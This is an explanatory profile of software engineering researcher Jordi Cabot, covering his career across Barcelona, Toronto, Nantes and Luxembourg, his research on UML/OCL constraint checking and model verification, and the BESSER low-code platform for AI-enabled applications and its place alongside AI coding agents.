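# Jordi Cabot: Career and Research in Software Engineering

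## Who is Jordi Cabot, and how did he get from Barcelona to Luxembourg?

Jordi Cabot Sagrera is a software engineering researcher from Barcelona. He heads the Software Engineering unit at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) and is an affiliate professor of computer science at the University of Luxembourg. Before that he led research groups in Nantes and Barcelona. Most of his work concerns ways of building software from abstract descriptions, so that people write less of the code by hand. He moved to Luxembourg in 2023 to set up BESSER, an open-source platform for building applications that contain AI. He has announced his job changes on his blog, Modeling Languages, since he left Toronto for Nantes. He gives his reasons for moving in these posts, though farewell posts tend to avoid criticism.

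### Models, UML and low-code

In software engineering, a model is an abstract description of one side of a system, such as the data it stores or the way it behaves. (Machine learning uses the word differently: an AI model is a program that has learned from data.)

Before anyone writes code for a veterinary clinic's booking system, somebody can draw three boxes, for owners, animals and appointments. Each box lists what the clinic needs to record, such as a name, a species or a time. Lines between the boxes show that an owner has one or more animals and that an appointment concerns exactly one animal. This drawing is a model, and the Unified Modeling Language (UML) is the standard notation for it. Rules that don't fit in a drawing, such as "No animal has two appointments at the same time", can be written in a companion text language, the Object Constraint Language (OCL).

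Many teams treat such a drawing as documentation and let it go out of date. In model-driven engineering (MDE), the drawing is the main thing the team works on. Tools read the model and generate all or part of the code from it. For the clinic, that would mean the database tables, the booking form and the check for double bookings. If the clinic later wants to record vaccinations, somebody changes the model and runs the generator again.

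A low-code platform offers much the same thing to people who want to write very little code. They describe an application's data and behavior, often in a graphical editor, and the platform generates most of the rest. Cabot, writing on Modeling Languages, regards low-code as one style of MDE, so he could take it up after two decades of work on models without changing fields.

### Barcelona, Toronto, Nantes

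Cabot received his doctorate in computer science from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in 2006. Ernest Teniente supervised his thesis, *Incremental integrity checking in UML/OCL conceptual schemas*, according to UOC's *Jordi Cabot Sagrera*. The thesis covers how to recheck a model's rules efficiently when the data change. ICREA's *Cabot Sagrera, Jordi* also lists a stay as a visiting researcher at the Politecnico di Milano.

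He was then a senior lecturer at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), the open university based in Barcelona, while also doing a postdoctoral stay with the software engineering group at the University of Toronto. He gave up both for a job in France, as he explained on Modeling Languages in the week after he started.

The French job was at the École des Mines de Nantes, an engineering school that is now part of IMT Atlantique. In the spring of 2015 Cabot said he had been there five years, so he must have arrived around 2010. He came to take over as leader of AtlanMod, a research team of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. For the first months he led the team with Jean Bézivin.

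AtlanMod was a prominent group when Cabot took over, and had produced several widely used modeling tools. The group's current description, NaoMod's *Nantes Software Modeling Group*, traces research on model-driven engineering (MDE) in the Nantes area back to 1990 and credits it with leading to two conference series, one of which is the MDE conference MODELS.

Cabot held the Nantes post on an Inria International Chair. According to the SOM Research Lab's *Jordi Cabot* (2015), his chair combined an associate professorship at the engineering school with the leadership of an Inria team.

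In 2012 he obtained his habilitation (*habilitation à diriger des recherches*) from the doctoral school in Nantes. This French qualification above the doctorate entitles the holder to supervise doctoral students independently. His habilitation lecture was titled "MDE 2.0.: pragmatic model verification and other stories".

When he left, Cabot wrote on Modeling Languages that in five years the team had produced over 100 publications, raised 3 million in funding and hired 19 people. His count appears to cover the team as a whole. The bibliographic site CSAuthors lists about 70 items under his name for 2010 through 2014 on its page *Jordi Cabot*. A team total above 100 is quite believable, since his colleagues also published without him.

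The AtlanMod team continued after Cabot left and is now called NaoMod. It is part of the Nantes computer science laboratory LS2N and has members from IMT Atlantique and Nantes Université. As of January 2025, Massimo Tisi led the team and Gerson Sunyé was his deputy, according to LS2N's *Naomod*. Both had written papers with Cabot.

### Back to Barcelona as an ICREA professor

Cabot left Nantes at the end of April 2015 and started in May as a research professor with ICREA, the Catalan Institution for Research and Advanced Studies. ICREA recruits senior scientists and places them in Catalan universities and research centers, which "borrow" them, as Cabot put it, to strengthen their research. It usually recruits from abroad. Cabot, who is from Barcelona, qualified through his time in Toronto and Nantes because, as he explained, ICREA counts anyone who has worked abroad for a few years as "foreign".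 It placed him at UOC, where he had previously been a lecturer.

He said he moved because he thought five years was the right time for a change and he wanted to lead a new team with complete freedom to rethink what to work on and how. His stated aim was to make software engineering research, including but not limited to MDE, as useful to society as possible. The new group was the SOM Research Lab (for Systems, Software and Models), part of UOC's Internet Interdisciplinary Institute. By September 2015, its research already extended beyond modeling to open-source communities and the role of AI in software development.

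Robert Clarisó, a colleague at UOC, gives a partial record of the lab's funding on his page *Research*, which lists the projects he took part in and what each received. It lists Cabot as principal investigator, alone or jointly, of five projects between 2017 and 2024 with a combined budget at UOC of about €773,000. The largest received roughly €312,000 and the smallest €57,000. Cabot also ran UOC's part of a sixth project, MegaM@Rt2, for which the page gives only a figure of €16.5 million, presumably the budget of the whole European consortium. The smallest grant paid for LOCOSS, a Spanish project on "low-code development of smart software" that Cabot and Clarisó led together from 2021. By "smart software" Cabot means software with AI components, such as a chatbot or a predictor, an idea that was later central to BESSER.

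Clarisó now leads the SOM Research Lab, according to his page in May 2026. The lab has continued related work. Clarisó and Javier Cánovas, another of Cabot's regular co-authors, have a project running from 2024 to 2027 on engineering methods for systems that contain generative AI.

Cabot was also a visiting professor at the Western Norway University of Applied Sciences at some point before 2023. He mentions the post in a conference profile, *Jordi Cabot*, but gives no dates.

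### Two start-ups

Cabot has co-founded two companies. The first, Nelio Software, worked with WordPress, the publishing system that runs a large share of the world's websites. It moved sites to WordPress from other systems and sold A/B testing, which means showing visitors two versions of a page to find out which works better. *Jordi Cabot*, a 2015 WordCamp Europe speaker page, introduces him as Nelio's co-founder. In *User:Softmodeling*, a later profile on WordPress's own documentation site, he describes himself as a "former co-founder", so he seems to have left the business in between. WordPress remained one of his research subjects, and the same profile mentions a special interest in how the software and its community develop.

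The second company, Xatkit, came directly out of his research. Cabot and Gwendal Daniel, a researcher in the SOM lab, had built an open-source tool for creating chatbots, and in 2020 they decided to turn it into a business. Their product was a chatbot for online shops. Once installed, it read the shop's product catalogue, set itself up and answered customers in English, Spanish or Catalan. UOC's *Digital assistants created for e-commerce which adapt themselves to each shop's needs* (2021) presents Xatkit as the university's fourth spin-off. The project won the jury award that year at Spin UOC, the university's entrepreneurship program.

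In 2021, Cabot published a short paper called *All Researchers Should Become Entrepreneurs* with Daniel, Hugo Bruneliere and Abel Gómez. They argued that industry invests too little in research and that academics should bring their ideas to market themselves. They saw small firms as good partners for this and said that researchers who can't find a suitable one should found one, "like we did with Xatkit".

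Xatkit existed as a registered business for two years at most. ICREA's yearbook entry for 2021, *Jordi Cabot*, dates its formal creation to that year, and Cabot and Daniel dissolved it at the end of 2022. The whole effort took four years, including the research phase and a period of market study and product work that the Catalan government funded. In Modeling Languages' *Birth and death of a commercial modeling tool* (2023), Cabot wrote that the end had a lot to do with personal changes. The timing fits, since he was working in Luxembourg two months after the dissolution. This also makes Xatkit weak evidence either way on whether academics make good founders, because nobody can tell how it would have done if its founders had stayed.

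### Luxembourg and the PEARL Chair

Cabot started at LIST on 1 March 2023 as head of a new unit. He waited to announce the move on his blog until he could also talk about BESSER, which he called the main reason for leaving Barcelona. He now had a particular project to build and funding for it. In 2015 he had given a much more general motive, that he wanted freedom to choose his topics.

The money came from the Luxembourg National Research Fund (FNR), through a competitive grant program called PEARL. The program aims to bring established, internationally recognized researchers to the country in fields that Luxembourg considers strategic. The fund offers the grants to Luxembourg's research institutions, which use them to recruit, according to Research Luxembourg's *SciLux podcast* (2023). A PEARL Chair is therefore an honor that also comes with money for hiring. Marc Schiltz, the head of the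 fund, was open about the recruitment and said he was glad "that we could convince" Cabot to come.

Cabot's chair is worth €3 million, according to FNR, nearly four times what the five UOC projects on Clarisó's list received together. The money goes to a single project, BESSER, which he planned to last five years. It is easy to see why this would attract a researcher who wanted to build a complete platform and had been combining national and European grants of very different sizes.

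The grant funds setting up and coordinating BESSER. LIST leads the project, and the University of Luxembourg takes part through SnT, its center for research on security, reliability and trust. Work began on 1 April 2023, a month after Cabot's arrival. LIST announced the award on 23 May in *Prof Jordi Cabot awarded FNR PEARL Chair* (2023).

ICREA's profile page still places him in Barcelona, listing UOC as his workplace with an office address there. UOC lists him as a former member, with 2022–2023 as his period as a researcher. An April 2026 version of the Luxembourg magazine Paperjam's page *Jordi Cabot* listed him as head of the LIST unit from March 2023 "until today".

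### Publications and honors

As of November 2025, CSAuthors credited Cabot with at least 324 papers between 2003 and 2024. The first came out three years before he finished his doctorate. The total includes books, preprints, workshop prefaces and an introduction to a journal's special issue, so the number of peer-reviewed papers is lower.

But it stops in 2024, and he has kept publishing. In October 2026, his page on the institute's research portal, LIST's *CABOT SAGRERA Jordi*, listed five papers from that year. All five involve neural networks or large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Judging by their titles, his recent work has moved far from the UML diagrams of his thesis, although one paper is about using a language model to help people build models of regulations.

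The ICREA professorship and the PEARL Chair are the most substantial honors he has received, since both came with a position or a budget. Others come from MODELS, the conference series with roots in Nantes. The organizers of its 2015 edition in Ottawa gave him one of their awards for outstanding committee service, according to the awards page on Umple's website, *ACM/IEEE 18th International Conference*. He edited that meeting's proceedings, *18th ACM/IEEE International Conference on Model Driven Engineering Languages and Systems* (2015), with Timothy Lethbridge and Alexander Egyed. In 2018 he became the elected chair of the steering committee that oversees the series, according to ICREA's yearbook entry for that year, and he served until 2020.

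## What did he contribute to the use of models in software?

Cabot first studied the rules in a model. He worked on how a system can enforce them without rereading all its data, and then on how a designer can find contradictions among them. In Nantes he took over a team that built tools for converting models from one form to another, and he became more interested in why so few people outside research use models.

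### Enforcing rules without rereading everything

An integrity constraint is a condition that a system's data must always satisfy, such as "Every product has a price above zero". In OCL, a designer writes it as an invariant, which has a context and a body. The context is the kind of object the rule applies to, and the body is an expression that must be true of every such object. In the body, "self" refers to the object being checked.

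The simplest way to enforce invariants is to test all of them on all the data after every change, but this gets slow as the data grow. Cabot Sagrera (2006), in *Incremental Integrity Checking in UML/OCL Conceptual Schemas*, compared 18 tools and methods for turning models into code and found that most could handle only simple invariants or checked more than they needed to. One tool, Together, retested a product's price whenever somebody changed the product's name. It also failed to test a delivery rule when a shipment's date changed, so bad data could get through.

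Database researchers already had incremental methods, which check only what a change could have affected. Cabot and his supervisor, Ernest Teniente, applied the idea to UML and OCL. In *Incremental Evaluation of OCL Constraints*, Cabot and Teniente López (2006) stressed that working on the model itself makes the results useful whatever technology a developer later chooses for the system.

Their method starts from structural events, which are elementary changes to the data, such as inserting a product, updating a price or removing a customer from a category. It finds the events that could violate each rule by splitting the rule's body into its operations and marking each part with a plus if an increase there could cause a violation, or a minus if a decrease could. For example, A > B can become false when A falls or B rises.

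For example, a rule might require every customer category to have at least three customers. Removing a customer from a category can break this rule, and so can creating a category, since a new one starts out empty. Adding a customer can't break it, but if the rule were "at most three", only adding one could. Cruder methods recheck a rule after any change to anything the rule refers to.

Next, the method follows the model's links back from whatever changed to find the objects that the event could have affected. If somebody changes a shipment's date, only the sales in that shipment can become late.

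The method also rewrites the rule to suit the event. In Cabot's example of an online shop, a rule with the sale as its context requires every shipment for a sale to go out within 30 days of the payment date. If a sale has three shipments and one gets a new date, the original rule compares the payment date with all three shipping dates, though two haven't changed. So the method creates a second version with the shipment as its context, which compares only the new date with the payment dates of the sales in that shipment. A third version, for when somebody assigns a sale to a shipment, compares just two dates.

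#### One price change

One of the shop's five rules, CorrectProduct, applies to each product and has the body `self.price>0 and self.maxDiscount<=60`. Inserting a product, updating its price or updating its maximum discount can break the rule. A price update can't make the discount condition false, so after one the method tests only `self.price>0`, and only on the product that changed.

The table compares this with a full check of all five rules, using invented sizes. There are 10,000 products, 15 of them restricted (not on sale to everyone, like some chemicals), and 5 categories with 1,000 customers each. Each customer has 10 sales, so there are 50,000 in all, and each sale has one shipment. The counts follow Cabot's formulas, which add up the objects each check has to read.

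| Rule | Requirement | Full check | After one price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValidShipDate | Shipments go out within 30 days of the payment date | 100,000 | 0 |
| CorrectProduct | Price is above zero and maximum discount is at most 60% | 10,000 | 1 |
| NotTooPendingSales | A customer's pending sales stay within the category's limit | 55,005 | 0 |
| AtLeastThreeCustomers | Each category has at least three customers | 5,005 | 0 |
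| NumberOfRestrictedProducts | There are at most 20 restricted products | 15 | 0 |
| All five | | 170,025 | 1 |

Cabot claims that his method is about as efficient as the established incremental methods for databases. His evidence for the shop is formulas like these, not measured running times. They are strong evidence that the method reads far fewer objects, but the time saved on a real database would also depend on how that database works.

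#### A harder rule

NotTooPendingSales takes more work to check because it depends on all of a customer's pending sales, whereas a product's price can be checked without looking at other products. A sale is pending if its payment date is still in the future, and a customer's pending sales must not add up to more than the limit for the customer's category. If a sale's amount changes, the system has to find the customer, add up that customer's pending sales and look up the category's limit. With the invented sizes, this takes 13 look-ups (the formula counts the changed sale twice), compared with 55,005 for a full check.

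Five kinds of event can break the rule. The original version has the category as its context and covers every customer in it. It suits a change to a category's limit, because any of the category's 1,000 customers could now be over the limit. That check reads 11,001 objects. The other four events are a new purchase, a changed amount, a changed payment date and a customer joining a category. Each affects only one customer, so the method creates a version with the customer as its context.

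#### Where the method stops helping

The method assumes that the data satisfied all the rules before the change. Suppose a product already has a price of −1. When somebody updates its discount, the method tests only the discount, so the bad price stays. A company would therefore need to run one full check before using the method on an old database.

For some rules, the method saves little work. After somebody adds a restricted product, for example, the system still has to count all the restricted products. Cabot also discusses a rule that no category may contain more than half of all customers. If a customer joins a category, the system only needs to check that category. But if a customer leaves the shop, the total falls, and the system has to check every category. The method also ignores the values involved, so raising a price from 5 to 6 triggers a check even though the increase can't break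 the rule. Cabot left using these values to avoid unnecessary checks to future work.

The output is an ordinary UML model that contains the rewritten rules, so existing code generators should need only minor changes to use it. It is larger than the original because it has to record events, but it grows in proportion to the number of rules. Cabot conceded that the extra complexity might not be worthwhile when there are few objects to check. Carol Cervelló and Raúl Solana helped him build a prototype, and he tested the database code for the shop on Oracle 9i. Almost ten years later, he wrote on Modeling Languages that the field had progressed since his thesis, "though not so much as you may think".

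### Finding models that can't work

In his thesis, Cabot assumed the model was correct and looked for bad data. But a model can itself be wrong, in that no data could satisfy it. He worked on this problem with two colleagues at UOC, and *UMLtoCSP* (Cabot, Clarisó and Riera, 2007) presents their tool for it.

In *Lightweight Model-Driven Engineering*, Cabot (2017) gives an example model with a single class, Person. Every person has exactly two parents, who are also persons, and an OCL rule adds that nobody can be their own ancestor. Only an empty database can satisfy this model, even though it seems to describe real families accurately. Each person needs two parents, who need two parents themselves, and so on. Because a database is finite, this chain must eventually return to someone already in it, who is then their own ancestor. An application that enforced the model would reject the first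 family anybody entered. One way to repair the model is to let some people have no recorded parents.

UMLtoCSP looks for such faults by translating the diagram and its rules into a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP). A CSP consists of unknowns, a finite range of values for each, and conditions that the values must meet together. Here the unknowns are the number of objects and links of each kind and the attribute values. The user sets the limits, such as "at most five persons". The ECLiPSe solver (unrelated to the Eclipse programming environment) first chooses the numbers of objects and links, then the attribute values. It continues until it finds a valid example or runs out of combinations.

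In *Verification of UML/OCL class diagrams using constraint programming*, Cabot, Clarisó and Riera (2008) also used the same search to look for redundant rules in a model. A rule isn't redundant if the solver can find data that break it but obey all the others.

Searching within fixed limits is known as bounded verification. If the solver finds an example, the result is conclusive, but a failed search only rules out examples within the limits. With a limit of five persons, the search for a valid family correctly fails, but it would also fail if the smallest valid family had six members. In the shop, a search for data with one category and at most two customers would fail although nothing is wrong with the model, because a category needs three customers.

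Cabot and Clarisó defended the approach in the magazine ERCIM News. Most problems in formal verification are either undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case, or take too much computation to solve for large models. Models are also often incomplete and keep changing. For software that isn't safety-critical, they argued, quick feedback on a large model is more useful than certainty about a small one, especially as many companies didn't verify their models at all. In his 2017 talk, Cabot said that a tool can have only two or three of four properties: automation, efficiency, expressiveness and completeness. UMLtoCSP gives up completeness. The phrase "pragmatic model verification", from the title of his habilitation lecture, fits this approach.

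This argument is good when the alternative is no checking, provided that users don't treat "nothing found" as conclusive. It is weaker on speed, since Cabot admitted on Modeling Languages that a designer sometimes has to wait "a lot" for an answer. He and Clarisó hoped that more companies would start to verify models, but their article has no figures on how many used the tool.

Choosing the limits was also difficult. Small limits make the search fast, but if it fails, a valid example may still exist outside them. *Smart bound selection for the verification of UML/OCL class diagrams* (Clarisó, González and Cabot, 2017) presents a technique that uses the model's own rules to suggest limits or tighten the user's. In the shop example, if there are two categories, there must be at least six customers, so the solver needn't try fewer. According to Modeling Languages, the technique adds little work,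 can cut the total time drastically, and never discards a valid example within the user's limits. It doesn't widen limits that are too narrow, though, so a failed search is still inconclusive.

### Transformations and old code in Nantes

In MDE, a model usually goes through several forms before it becomes code, and somebody has to write the programs that convert one form into the next. AtlanMod's language for writing these programs is ATL. An ATL program consists of rules such as "For each class in the diagram, create a database table". For the veterinary clinic's diagram, this rule would create tables for owners, animals and appointments. Other rules would add the columns and the links between the tables.

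Cabot did not invent ATL; the team was already writing about the tool's evolution in 2010, around the time he arrived. Under him, one of the team's aims was to make ATL handle very large models, which he called a key problem in industry. *MDE to the people* (Cabot, 2013) lists incremental, lazy and parallel versions of ATL. An incremental transformation redoes only what a change affects, the same idea as in his thesis. A lazy one produces a piece of the output only when it is needed, and a parallel one divides the work among several processors. The team also applied his interest in verification to transformations, since an error in a transformation ends up in the software. One result was ATLTest, which derives test models from a transformation's code.

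MoDisco, another AtlanMod tool, works in the opposite direction, from existing software to models. This process, called reverse engineering, helps companies that depend on old systems nobody fully understands. Components called discoverers read source code, databases and configuration files and turn them into initial models that leave nothing out. Other components can use these models to produce documentation, measure the code's quality or help move the system to newer technology. By 2013, the team was also working on extracting business rules and security policies from code. In his slides, Cabot presents all this as the team's work and doesn't distinguish what he inherited in MoDisco from what the team added under him.

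He kept using the idea in Barcelona, where his lab developed JSON Discoverer. The tool infers the model implicit in files written in JSON, a common format for data on the web.

Tools like these need someone to maintain them. *Industrialization of Research Tools* (2010), a paper about AtlanMod's experience with ATL, notes that most research tools never get beyond a proof of concept. Companies find them too risky because the tools lack a proper user interface, documentation, support and some features. The paper advises research teams to find a technology provider as a partner and turn the prototype into a product together. That is sensible, since academics get little credit for writing manuals or fixing other people's installations. But the advice is based on one well-known tool, and a team with an obscure prototype may struggle to interest a partner. With Xatkit, Cabot later tried founding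 the company himself.

### Getting people to use models

Cabot wrote the textbook *Model-Driven Software Engineering in Practice* with Marco Brambilla and Manuel Wimmer. He knew Brambilla from his five months at the Politecnico di Milano. He later used one of the book's examples, a "trivial" class diagram, on Modeling Languages to show that even simple diagrams with no OCL rules can be wrong.

Cabot found modeling difficult to teach. In his 2017 talk, he described two attempts at a 45-hour course. In the first, students built their own modeling languages and code generators, which was too complicated and prepared them for a job that few would have. In the second, they used existing tools to extract UML models from Java code and to generate a simple web application. He thought this approach was better in theory, but the tools were hard to install, crashed and corrupted the students' projects.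 The examples were also part of the problem, because ordinary programming frameworks could already generate that kind of application. He advised instructors to choose a repetitive task and to change the requirements late, when a generator saves the most work.

He also wanted users to have a say in the design of modeling languages. Experts in a field such as logistics may need a small language of their own, but a programmer usually designs it, and the experts see it when it is nearly finished. Collaboro, which the Nantes team was developing by 2013, let them discuss a language while it was being designed, propose changes to its concepts or notation, and vote on them. Cabot acknowledged that this wasn't enough, because users still had to express their proposals in abstract terms. He suggested letting them work from examples instead.

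In 2017 Cabot told an audience that most research papers on MDE were "completely irrelevant" for most end-users. One of his examples was work on running ATL on MapReduce, a programming model that spreads a computation over many machines. This was partly self-criticism, since his team in Nantes had worked on parallel ATL. The criticism is also a little unfair, because companies with huge models do need fast transformations, even if most people who might use a model don't. He asked for more research on useful topics and for versions of MDE adapted to particular fields. He also proposed adding AI to modeling tools, for example as an assistant for the modeler, a reviewer that comments on a model in real time or a code generator that imitates a company's programming style.

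## What is he building in Luxembourg?

At LIST, Cabot is building BESSER, the low-code platform for applications with AI that he moved to Luxembourg to create. The name is short for "BEtter Smart Software fastER". His PEARL grant pays for the work until 31 March 2028, according to *Building bEtter Smart Software fastER (BESSER)*, a page on the European AI-on-Demand Platform.

### Why another low-code platform?

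LIST's project page, *BESSER*, describes software development as being in "a state of constant crisis". Organizations need more software in less time, and more of it has to include AI, for example to talk to users or predict what they will do. Cabot wants people who aren't programmers to be able to build some of this software themselves.

Vendors of commercial low-code platforms already promise this. In *Building BESSER*, Alfonso, Conrardy and colleagues (2024) accept that products such as Mendix and OutSystems excel at building ordinary web applications that store and display data. But they complain that AI usually comes as an add-on, such as a link to another company's chatbot, and that customers often can't see the code behind their own applications. A customer who leaves such a vendor may have to rebuild its applications from scratch.

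LIST says that BESSER will be "the world's first open source intelligent low-code platform", but doesn't compare it with other open-source tools to support the claim.

Eight people wrote the 2024 paper. Iván Alfonso and Armen Sulejmani published most of the platform's early releases, and Aaron Conrardy works on it at LIST and the university. Marcos Gomez-Vazquez has worked with Cabot on chatbots and bias tests. The other four were Atefeh Nirumand, Fitash Ul Haq, Jean-Sébastien Sottet and Cabot.

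### From a model to code

Users describe an application in B-UML, BESSER's simplified version of UML, using only the parts of the language their project needs. B-UML's class diagrams work much like the one for the veterinary clinic. Other parts cover screens, OCL rules, chatbots and the servers an application runs on. BESSER's documentation from May 2026 also lists neural networks and quantum programs.

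The team adapted the UML standard by dropping what they didn't need and adding details that code generators often require, such as a way to mark the attribute that identifies an object (a book's ISBN, for instance).

The team wrote BESSER in Python because it is the usual language for machine learning, although most modeling tools use Java. B-UML is itself a Python library, so users who can't express something in a diagram can write it in ordinary code. The team based this decision on experience with earlier tools, citing Xatkit, which came from the start-up that Cabot had just closed.

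A code generator in BESSER uses templates, which are pieces of code with gaps. To produce Python classes, the generator writes a definition for each class in the model, filling in its name and adding a line for each attribute. Other templates turn the same model class into a database table or part of a website. BESSER had 19 generators in 2026, according to Modeling Languages. They are deterministic, so the same model always produces the same code.

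The team built a chatbot framework, now the BESSER Agentic Framework. It treats a conversation as a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. A library's chatbot might wait in a starting state until somebody asks about opening hours. The framework then matches the question to an "intent", meaning something a user may want, and moves to a state whose action is to reply with the hours. An action can also run a Python function or pass the question to a large language model. The language model's answers can vary, but a reply the designer wrote, such as the opening hours, stays the same. *A Low-Code Approach for the Automatic Personalization of Conversational Agents* (2026) adds a way for users to define variants of a chatbot for different kinds of people.

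When version 1 came out, Cabot wrote on Modeling Languages that it was useful for "innovators" and researchers but "not so much for end-users yet". Version 2 added the graphical editor and version 3 added chatbot models, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of besser*. The editor is free and runs in a browser, and several people can work on the same model at once. The team added a generator for mobile apps in version 1.2, but the 2026 documentation marks it as deprecated.

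### A library with a chatbot

*Low-Code and No-Code with BESSER to Create and Deploy Smart Web Applications* (Alfonso, Sulejmani and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the whole process with a library website that includes a chatbot to answer frequently asked questions.

The application needs three models. The first is a class diagram of the library's data, such as books and authors. The second describes the pages. A user drags components such as tables and forms onto a blank page and links them to the classes so that, for example, a table shows the library's books. The third describes the chatbot's states, intents and replies. The user then uses the editor to generate and deploy the application.

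| Part | What a person supplies | What BESSER produces |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Class diagram | Database structure, data checks, and functions to create, read, change and delete records |
| Pages | Layout and links to the data | A web interface with tables, forms and charts |
| Chatbot | States, intents and replies | A Python program and a chat window on the site |
| Hosting | Free accounts on GitHub and Render | A code repository and the settings for Render's servers |

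BESSER puts the code in a new repository on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Render, a hosting company, reads the settings file there, starts the servers and gives the site a public address, so nobody has to configure a server by hand.

A person still has to write any code the templates don't cover, such as the calculation of overdue fines if the library charges them. The project advises users to keep such code in separate files, because rerunning a generator would overwrite changes to the files it produced.

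The demonstration's only performance figure is that going from an edited model to a public website typically takes "a few minutes". The paper doesn't explain how the team measured this, and the figure excludes the time needed to design the models, which the demonstration supplies ready-made. There is no user study or comparison with another tool. Neither the 2024 and 2026 papers nor the documentation gives the number of users.

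The team has used BESSER in at least one real project, Climaborough, which the European Union co-funds. The project needed dashboards to show how well climate measures work and how close a goal such as net neutrality is. BESSER generated the database structure, and the team began building a dedicated generator for the charts. *Building BESSER* describes the early work, and *Low-code to fight climate change* (2025) is a later paper on the project. This is good evidence that BESSER is useful to the people who made it, though evidence that outsiders can use it without their help would be more valuable at this stage.

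Cabot has tried to reach those outsiders with *The Low-Code Handbook*, which he self-published in October 2024. It explains who low-code is for, what people can build with it, how to choose a tool and how to add AI to an application. FNR's *The low-code handbook* says the book aims to bring BESSER's results to non-programmers, and recommends low-code to scientists in particular. A laboratory could describe the data it collects and generate the software to store, clean and display them.

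### Getting models without drawing them

Low-code reduces programming, but somebody still has to make the models, and an application with AI needs more of them. Cabot proposes "low-modeling", which means generating first versions of the models too. In *Low-Modeling of Software Systems* (Cabot, 2024), he groups the techniques for doing this into three kinds.

The simplest technique uses fixed rules. If a model contains a class for books, the application will almost certainly need ways to add, view, change and delete books, so a tool can add these operations automatically. A tool can also use existing knowledge, such as a thesaurus or models from earlier projects, to suggest missing concepts. Machine learning can infer a model from interviews, manuals and other documents. Cabot considers this the most powerful approach but also the riskiest, because nothing guarantees the quality of the result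 and people have to spend the most time reviewing it.

He illustrates low-modeling with chatbots that answer questions about public data. Suppose a city publishes a table of its trees, with columns for species, district and height. A program reads the table, recognizes height as a number, and treats districts as categories because that column has only a few different values. It can add synonyms from a thesaurus. Rules then turn this description into intents, which might include counting the trees in a district or finding the tallest one, and a generator produces the chatbot. People can inspect and correct the models at each step.

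Building each chatbot by hand would be too slow for the huge number of public datasets, and translating every question into a database query would risk wrong answers. Gomez-Vazquez and Clarisó worked on the method with Cabot. His paper explains how it works but gives no figures on how well the chatbots answer.

BESSER now includes several forms of low-modeling. Users can upload a photograph of a whiteboard diagram, and a language model converts it into B-UML. The platform can also extract models from sketches of an application's screens and from knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. The editor also has an AI assistant. To support research on such assistants, the team has published a dataset of more than 5,000 B-UML models, according to BESSER's documentation. The broader plan is to infer every kind of model an AI application needs and keep the models consistent with one another,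 which is much harder.

### Do AI coding agents make low-code unnecessary?

An AI coding agent can now build an application as small as the library from a plain-language description. In "vibe coding", people let the AI write the code and judge it mainly by whether the application works. If it does, drawing a class diagram first looks like a waste of time. Cabot acknowledges that some people have declared low-code dead and that large low-code companies now market themselves as "agentic".

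His first detailed reply was *Vibe Modeling* (Cabot, 2025), in which he proposed that people talk to an AI agent that produces models instead of code. The user checks the models, and an ordinary generator writes the program. He claimed that people who can't program can understand a model more easily than code, and that a deterministic generator will turn a good model into good code every time. He also admitted that vibe coding was now "a solid competitor" in prototypes and personal projects, which used to be a natural market for low-code.

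In *Vibe-driven model-based engineering*, Cabot (2026) accepted that AI could also write the code, for example when no generator exists for the technology a customer wants. The agent would work from a model that people had reviewed. A team could generate the core of a system with templates and let an agent improve its appearance, or start with a quick AI-written prototype and generate the final version from models. This makes his position more practical, but code written by an agent lacks the guarantee that came with the generator.

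The team has accordingly built a BESSER server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to use other software. The server lets an agent create B-UML models and call the generators. Modeling Languages' *Modeling skills for AI agents thanks to MCP support* introduced the feature. The team also publishes "skills", written instructions that tell an agent to make a model, validate it, run a generator and only then add its own code. By November 2026, BESSER's documentation for version 8 described a "Spec-Driven Agent" that builds an application from a model the user has reviewed.

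Cabot's claim about reliability is partly right. He wrote in 2026 that code generated from a correct model doesn't need testing if the templates work, because a team can test the templates once for all projects. But BESSER's own release notes list mistakes in generated code, so a customer would be unwise to skip testing. Version 4.1.1, for example, fixed a generator that misrepresented relationships between classes. Templates do make mistakes easier to fix, because one correction repairs every application that someone regenerates, whereas if an agent makes the same mistake in ten applications, someone has to find it in each one.

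It is also easy to overestimate how well people can check a model. Cabot's own family diagram, in which everyone has two parents, looks right but can't work. His 2025 paper notes that language models had trouble identifying the relationships between classes, and a non-expert could miss errors in these. An automatic check like UMLtoCSP's might help more than asking the user to look again.

Cost is a weak argument against agents for small jobs. *ADK Arena* (2026) had two AI models write AI agents with 51 different development frameworks. Of the 408 results, 232 (57%) passed all three levels of checks, and the average cost per agent ranged from $0.60 to $3.40 across frameworks. Success depended a lot on the framework, and agents built with two of the easiest ones passed on all four benchmarks with both AI models. Stronger AI models have come out since the study appeared in June.

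Agents have more trouble when the requirements keep changing. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that letting agents correct their work led to more successful final results but used 47.2% more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Grok 4.6 and GLM 5.3 had similar success rates, but GLM 5.3 used about seven times as many tokens per successful delivery. Grok 4.6 was worse at preserving what had worked before, and in several cases GLM 5.3 didn't meet the exact requirements for how parts of the software should connect.

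Generating code from a model should reduce these problems. If the library adds a field to its books, somebody changes the model once and the database and web server stay consistent. Handwritten code can still break, though, and the benchmark didn't test BESSER. Giving agents a precise description to work from has some support. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that careful specifications can substantially reduce token use on some tasks. A well-written page of text might achieve the same as a UML diagram.

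In November 2026, Modeling Languages' *Reliable agentic development with BESSER* promised applications that are "cheaper and more reliable than with plain vibe coding". Cabot's 2025 and 2026 papers contain no experiment that establishes this. A fair test would have the same agent build the same application with and without BESSER, change the requirements several times, and measure the faults and the money and time spent, including the time people spend reviewing models.

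The objection to low-code is hard to answer for a small application that nobody will maintain for long. Cabot has a better case for systems that last for years and have many parts that must be consistent with each other. Even for these systems, his approach may need fewer people drawing diagrams and more agents using his generators. A reader of Modeling Languages suggested that AI could write new templates, which people would test once and then reuse. Cabot called this "a real possibility", and it would keep the part of his approach that is hardest for agents to replace.

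### Testing AI components for bias

One of BESSER's aims, according to its website, is to make ethical requirements easier to specify and test. Cabot's work in this area includes LangBiTe, an open-source tool for finding social bias in language models. Sergio Morales and Clarisó at UOC worked on it with him.

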